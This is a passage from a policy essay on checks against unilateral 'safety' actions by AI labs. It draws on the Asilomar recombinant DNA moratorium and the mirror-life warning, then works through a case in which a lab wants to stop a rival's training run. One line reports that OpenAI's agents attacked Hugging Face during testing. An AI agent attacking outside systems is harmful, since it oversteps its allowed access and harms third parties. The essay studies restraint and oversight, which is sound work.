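The laboratory may also be honestly mistaken, especially if its evidence comes from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had found an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Others could easily test this attack by running the code, and the designers later withdrew the scheme. Subtler results need careful human checking, which secrecy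 limits. Nobody should take a drastic step based on secret evidence that only its discoverers have examined.

Companies may also cite safety to protect a commercial lead. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training methods, giving both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders could not tell how much each mattered. Conjecture's definition has the same weakness, since keeping a faster training technique secret both reduces danger and preserves a commercial advantage. One test is whether the company trains its own products with the technique. If it does so while believing that faster progress is too dangerous for everyone else, it is at least partly protecting its lead. A sincere company could stop using the technique, or use it only for safety research and let an embedded evaluator confirm this.

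Governments can abuse secrecy as well. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly. He approves of how officials handled the encryption findings. But companies can't appeal to the public against a secret decision, and voters can't judge whether officials treat all companies alike. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it can use an unrepaired weakness in encryption to read other countries' messages. In this case it urged everyone to repair the weakness quickly, but a future discoverer would still be wise to tell a second office whose only job is defence.

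Labelling information hazardous would be most dangerous if it hid a unilateral safety action. A group preparing to disable its rivals could sincerely believe that its plan is too dangerous to discuss, and a strict "need to know" rule would keep doubtful colleagues from hearing of it. Under Conjecture's rules, for instance, people working on a secret project should normally tell colleagues only that they are working on one. The rules cover research on AI capabilities, but another organisation could apply the same rules to a plan of attack.

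A secrecy policy should allow a group to hide how a method works, but never that it intends to use the method against somebody. At least one person outside the organisation should know of every such plan and have the right to refer it for review. Nondisclosure agreements should also let employees report a hidden plan to a regulator, which they can do without revealing the technical details. Each secret should have an expiry date, after which someone who did not work on the project decides whether to renew it. Otherwise a group could keep a plan secret for years only because no one who knew about it had asked whether the danger was still real.

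## Using the checks together: two scientific precedents and a worked case

Someone facing a real decision would need several of these checks at once. Biologists have twice combined them to hold back research that might have released a dangerous organism. Both cases give some idea of what restraint requires and how much of it AI laboratories could copy.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to warn him that *E. coli*, the bacterium that might end up carrying the virus's genes, lives in the human gut. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and put off the worrying part of the experiment that autumn, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). After these events, Fredrickson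 directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, so he was writing partly about his own agency.

One laboratory's caution could not stop research elsewhere. By June 1973 other researchers had learned to join DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974.

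The result was a public letter, published in *Science* on 26 July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to draft rules and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done the leading experiments and so had the most to lose from a pause.

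The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists protested. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this is hard to prove. Private promises in the same field had been less reliable. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, required outsiders to sign an agreement on precautions before receiving his hybrid viruses, and Fredrickson records that a number of them broke it. The moratorium was public and specific, and a scientist who ignored it would have revealed it by publishing the results.

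The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 invited participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Working groups proposed rules for different kinds of experiment. The virus group thought existing precautions for moderately risky cancer viruses would be enough for most work. Lewis alone dissented, asking for weakened carriers that could not spread. A day later the group issued a new, unanimous report that endorsed this kind of protection for experiments that put viral or animal genes into bacteria.

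The organisers stayed up on the last night to draft a statement, and Berg had until noon the next day to get it approved. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, suggested testing opinion on one sentence, which said that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. Nearly everyone raised a hand in favour. After a morning of amendments, Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause.

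Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium and the meeting as a way of lifting the unilateralist's curse by consensus. The process was closer to a vote with a high quota, since a handful of people could have blocked the agreement if the organisers had required unanimity. It also had obvious flaws, because people voted in a hurry, in front of their colleagues, on a text that was still changing.

The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full guidelines, issued in July 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. The middle level required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone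 who disobeyed. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as experience suggested that the danger was small.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

The main criticism is that scientists kept the decision to themselves. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists. The group argued that the profession could not regulate the technology wisely alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter. That evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson writes that this strengthened their resolve to "close ranks". The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

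Fredrickson describes five years of public quarrels after the meeting. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, argues that Asilomar may have made it harder for scientists to consider public concerns around the world (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025). The historian Luis Campos finds that some people remember the meeting as a model of responsibility, others remember it as elitist, and a third group thinks it disrupted research needlessly (Rice Magazine, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

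The complaint about exclusion is stronger, because there is evidence that outsiders could have helped. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of local residents to study it. After several months the residents recommended letting the work continue with some extra precautions. They had no special training but reached much the same conclusion as the experts. If people like them had been at Asilomar, the decision might have been the same but easier to accept.

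The objection that the pause was unnecessary relies on knowledge nobody had in 1974. The pause delayed some scientists' work on certain experiments by about seven months, which was a small sacrifice for finding out whether they could proceed safely.

### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

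In December 2024, 38 scientists advised that nobody should build a mirror bacterium (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Making the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories would not be enough, because others could remove that safeguard fairly easily once the bacterium existed. The benefits would be small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it.

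Some of these scientists had wanted to build mirror life. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million National Science Foundation grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, who had worked towards such cells, became one of the leading voices against them. Her opposition is much stronger evidence than a refusal from somebody who never wanted the project, because she had an interest in going ahead. Still, the scientists' position does not count as 38 separate refusals, because they wrote one article based on one shared report.

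The case also remains uncertain. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* notes that British scientific advisers thought a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it less able to infect normal cells.

The warning has won broad agreement but led to few rules. Think Global Health reports that researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Some of the scientists behind the warning say that self-restraint is not enough and that governments must make lasting policy. Adamala and her colleagues had asked funders to refuse such projects and governments to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* still calls for global rules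 and for suppliers to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. KZ24 describes a conference on the subject in Singapore on 28 September 2026. No government appears to have passed a law specifically against mirror life.

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, observes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-universal agreement suggests. One difficulty is deciding where research should stop, because work on mirror molecules for medicine also brings a mirror cell closer. The signed statement doesn't settle who would decide whether new evidence was convincing, and the call to prohibit superintelligence has the same gap.

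### What made restraint possible

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew each other. Nobody can build mirror life yet, so an agreement not to try doesn't require anyone to give up something they already have. In both cases, the scientists also had similar goals, which were to do useful research and avoid an epidemic.

Little money seemed to be at stake at Asilomar, but participants knew less about this than they should have. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), one of the organisers found out and kept quiet because the news would probably have wrecked the meeting. The patent eventually earned the inventors' universities more than 200 million dollars. If participants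 had known what the technique would be worth, they might have found it harder to trust each other.

Berg came to doubt that anyone could repeat Asilomar. In a 2008 essay described in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, he wrote that most of the biologists at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, but that many biologists now worked for companies.

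AI laboratories have one of these advantages, since only a few companies train the most advanced models. Their leaders also say they fear similar disasters. But they disagree about how likely a disaster is, and any of them could lose its place in a very valuable market by pausing. Mirror bacteria have substitutes, but a more capable model is the product an AI company wants to sell. No single funder can cut off an AI laboratory that breaks the rules, as the NIH could with biology laboratories. Biologists could also meet and agree on a pause without much fear of being sued, whereas AI companies already face an antitrust suit.

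A more important difference for unilateral safety action is that Berg and Adamala asked scientists, including themselves, to stop doing something, and neither proposed disabling anyone else's laboratory. Their success is therefore fair evidence that experts can agree to hold back, but hardly any evidence that experts could approve an attack wisely.

### A rival's training run, with two weeks to go

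Suppose a laboratory believes that a rival's training run will produce a system nobody can control. The laboratory thinks it could stop the run, which will finish in two weeks. Since private approval can't make an attack lawful, the checks can only end the plan or turn it into a well-supported request for a government to act.

On the first day the laboratory should stop all preparations and write down its claim, its evidence and what would change its mind. An outsider should keep a dated copy. The laboratory should also tell the officials it has already named that a serious warning may be coming, because a government that first hears of the problem on day twelve can do very little.

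The laboratory should then warn the rival, because only the rival can remove the danger immediately and lawfully. The warning should describe the suspected fault and the evidence for it, but not the laboratory's plan, since a threat might make the rival hurry. The rival gets perhaps three days to reply. The laboratory should drop the plan if the rival stops the run or shows that the laboratory has misunderstood it, or if an evaluator embedded at the rival confirms that the fault is absent. A rude reply or no reply does not establish whether the danger is real, so the laboratory moves on to the next step.

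By the fifth day it should know why others have not acted. Without mentioning its own plan, it can ask laboratories and researchers who have seen the same evidence whether they consider the run dangerous and what they think should be done. If two groups that share its fears and could have intervened separately concluded that intervening would make matters worse, it should drop the plan. Inaction by groups that never looked at the run is not evidence for or against intervening.

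Reviewers then have about five days, slightly less than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, so the review has to be narrow. A panel chosen before the crisis should consider whether the run is likely to end in disaster, whether a milder step could prevent this, and what would happen if the laboratory were wrong. The plan should end if the panel can't confirm the central claim from the original evidence, finds a milder step that nobody has tried, or doesn't answer in time. Even a favourable panel approves only the warning that the laboratory will take to the government.

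The laboratory can spend the following two days invoking any commitments its rival has made. If the rival has promised to pause under stated conditions, an independent body should decide whether those conditions now hold. If they don't, or if the rival keeps its promise, the laboratory should drop its plan. The leading laboratories currently have no such agreement, so the laboratory can only take legal advice, then offer to stop its own comparable work and ask the rival to do the same. If it won't make that offer, it should drop the plan, because it is asking its rival to accept a restriction that it refuses to accept itself.

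That leaves the government two or three days to decide. Officials may order the rival to stop, ask for an inspection, or conclude that the run is safe. If the rival is in another country, they can first use whatever channel exists for reporting incidents. The laboratory drops its own plan whatever officials decide, even if they don't respond.

Supporters of pivotal acts will object that a procedure which can never approve acting alone by force is simply a prohibition, and that its steps add nothing. It does prohibit such action, but the steps still affect what happens to the run. By day fourteen the rival, several competitors, a panel and a government have all seen the evidence, and any of them may have found a lawful way to stop the run or a mistake in the warning. The objection holds only when the laboratory is right and everyone else is wrong or too slow. The procedure would then fail,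 perhaps fatally, but a laboratory that has misjudged the danger will feel just as sure that it is in that situation.

### The same case with two hours to go

With two hours left, the laboratory no longer has time to take the steps one after another. It should have different people call the government and the rival at the same time. If the rival agrees to pause for even a day, the emergency is over and the longer procedure can start.

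The laboratory has no time to question other laboratories. It can consult records of earlier refusals, if anyone has kept them, and a relevant refusal on the merits should end the plan. One reviewer on call could check whether the facts match conditions that a full panel approved in advance. If no panel has approved such conditions, the reviewer can only help make the warning clearer. The laboratory can invoke an existing commitment but can't negotiate a new one.

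Haste weakens each check and leaves time for fewer of them. In the earlier example, a harmful plan worth −1 passed its proposer's own judgment and two independent panels about 0.4% of the time. Suppose hurrying doubles the spread of everyone's errors and leaves time for only one reviewer. The proposer and the reviewer then each have a 31% chance of wrongly approving the plan, and the chance that both do is nearly 10% (0.31 squared). The chance that a good plan passes also falls, from 60% to 48%. These figures are illustrative, but they give a reason to demand more evidence as time runs out, even though people usually accept less then.

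The deadline needs checking too. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so somebody should ask why the laboratory has only just noticed the danger. An eager employee may have withheld the warning until there was no time to argue, or a third party may have invented it to start a fight. The danger also doesn't always begin when training ends, since the rival may be able to isolate the finished system. However, OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face during testing.

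If the two hours pass without an answer, the laboratory should not touch the rival's systems. It can still secure its own systems, pause its own work and keep calling. Anyone who wants better options in such an emergency has to arrange them beforehand, by choosing the reviewers, agreeing on the conditions and making sure somebody in government will answer the phone.

### The five checks compared

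The times in the table are rough estimates for a group that has already agreed on its rules. Without such rules, only interpreting other people's restraint and keeping a secret are possible within hours.

| Check | Conditions needed | Time taken | Main failure | Likeliest exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading other people's restraint | Others could have acted, share the goal and judged separately | Minutes with written records, days without | Counting people who never considered the step or who copied each other | A laboratory that feigns restraint so that its rivals stand aside |
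| Voting with a quota | Competent voters who accept the result, and a neutral question | Hours to days | Errors that all the voters share, or spoiling if everyone must agree | The proposer who words the question, or the last voter to agree |
| External review | Reviewers whom the proposer did not choose, with access to the original evidence | One week to several months | Reviewers who share the proposer's assumptions or see only selected evidence | A proposer who tries one reviewer after another |
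| Conditional commitments with laboratories or governments | A clear trigger, inspection, a penalty and legal permission | Months to negotiate, days to invoke | Vague terms, free riding or a government that doesn't respond | A laboratory or state that uses the pause to catch up, or leaders who want a cartel |
| Restricting dangerous information | Few people who know, all of them reliable | Immediate, but it lasts only until a leak or a second discovery | Too little scrutiny of what the secret contains | A group that hides weak evidence or its own drastic plan |
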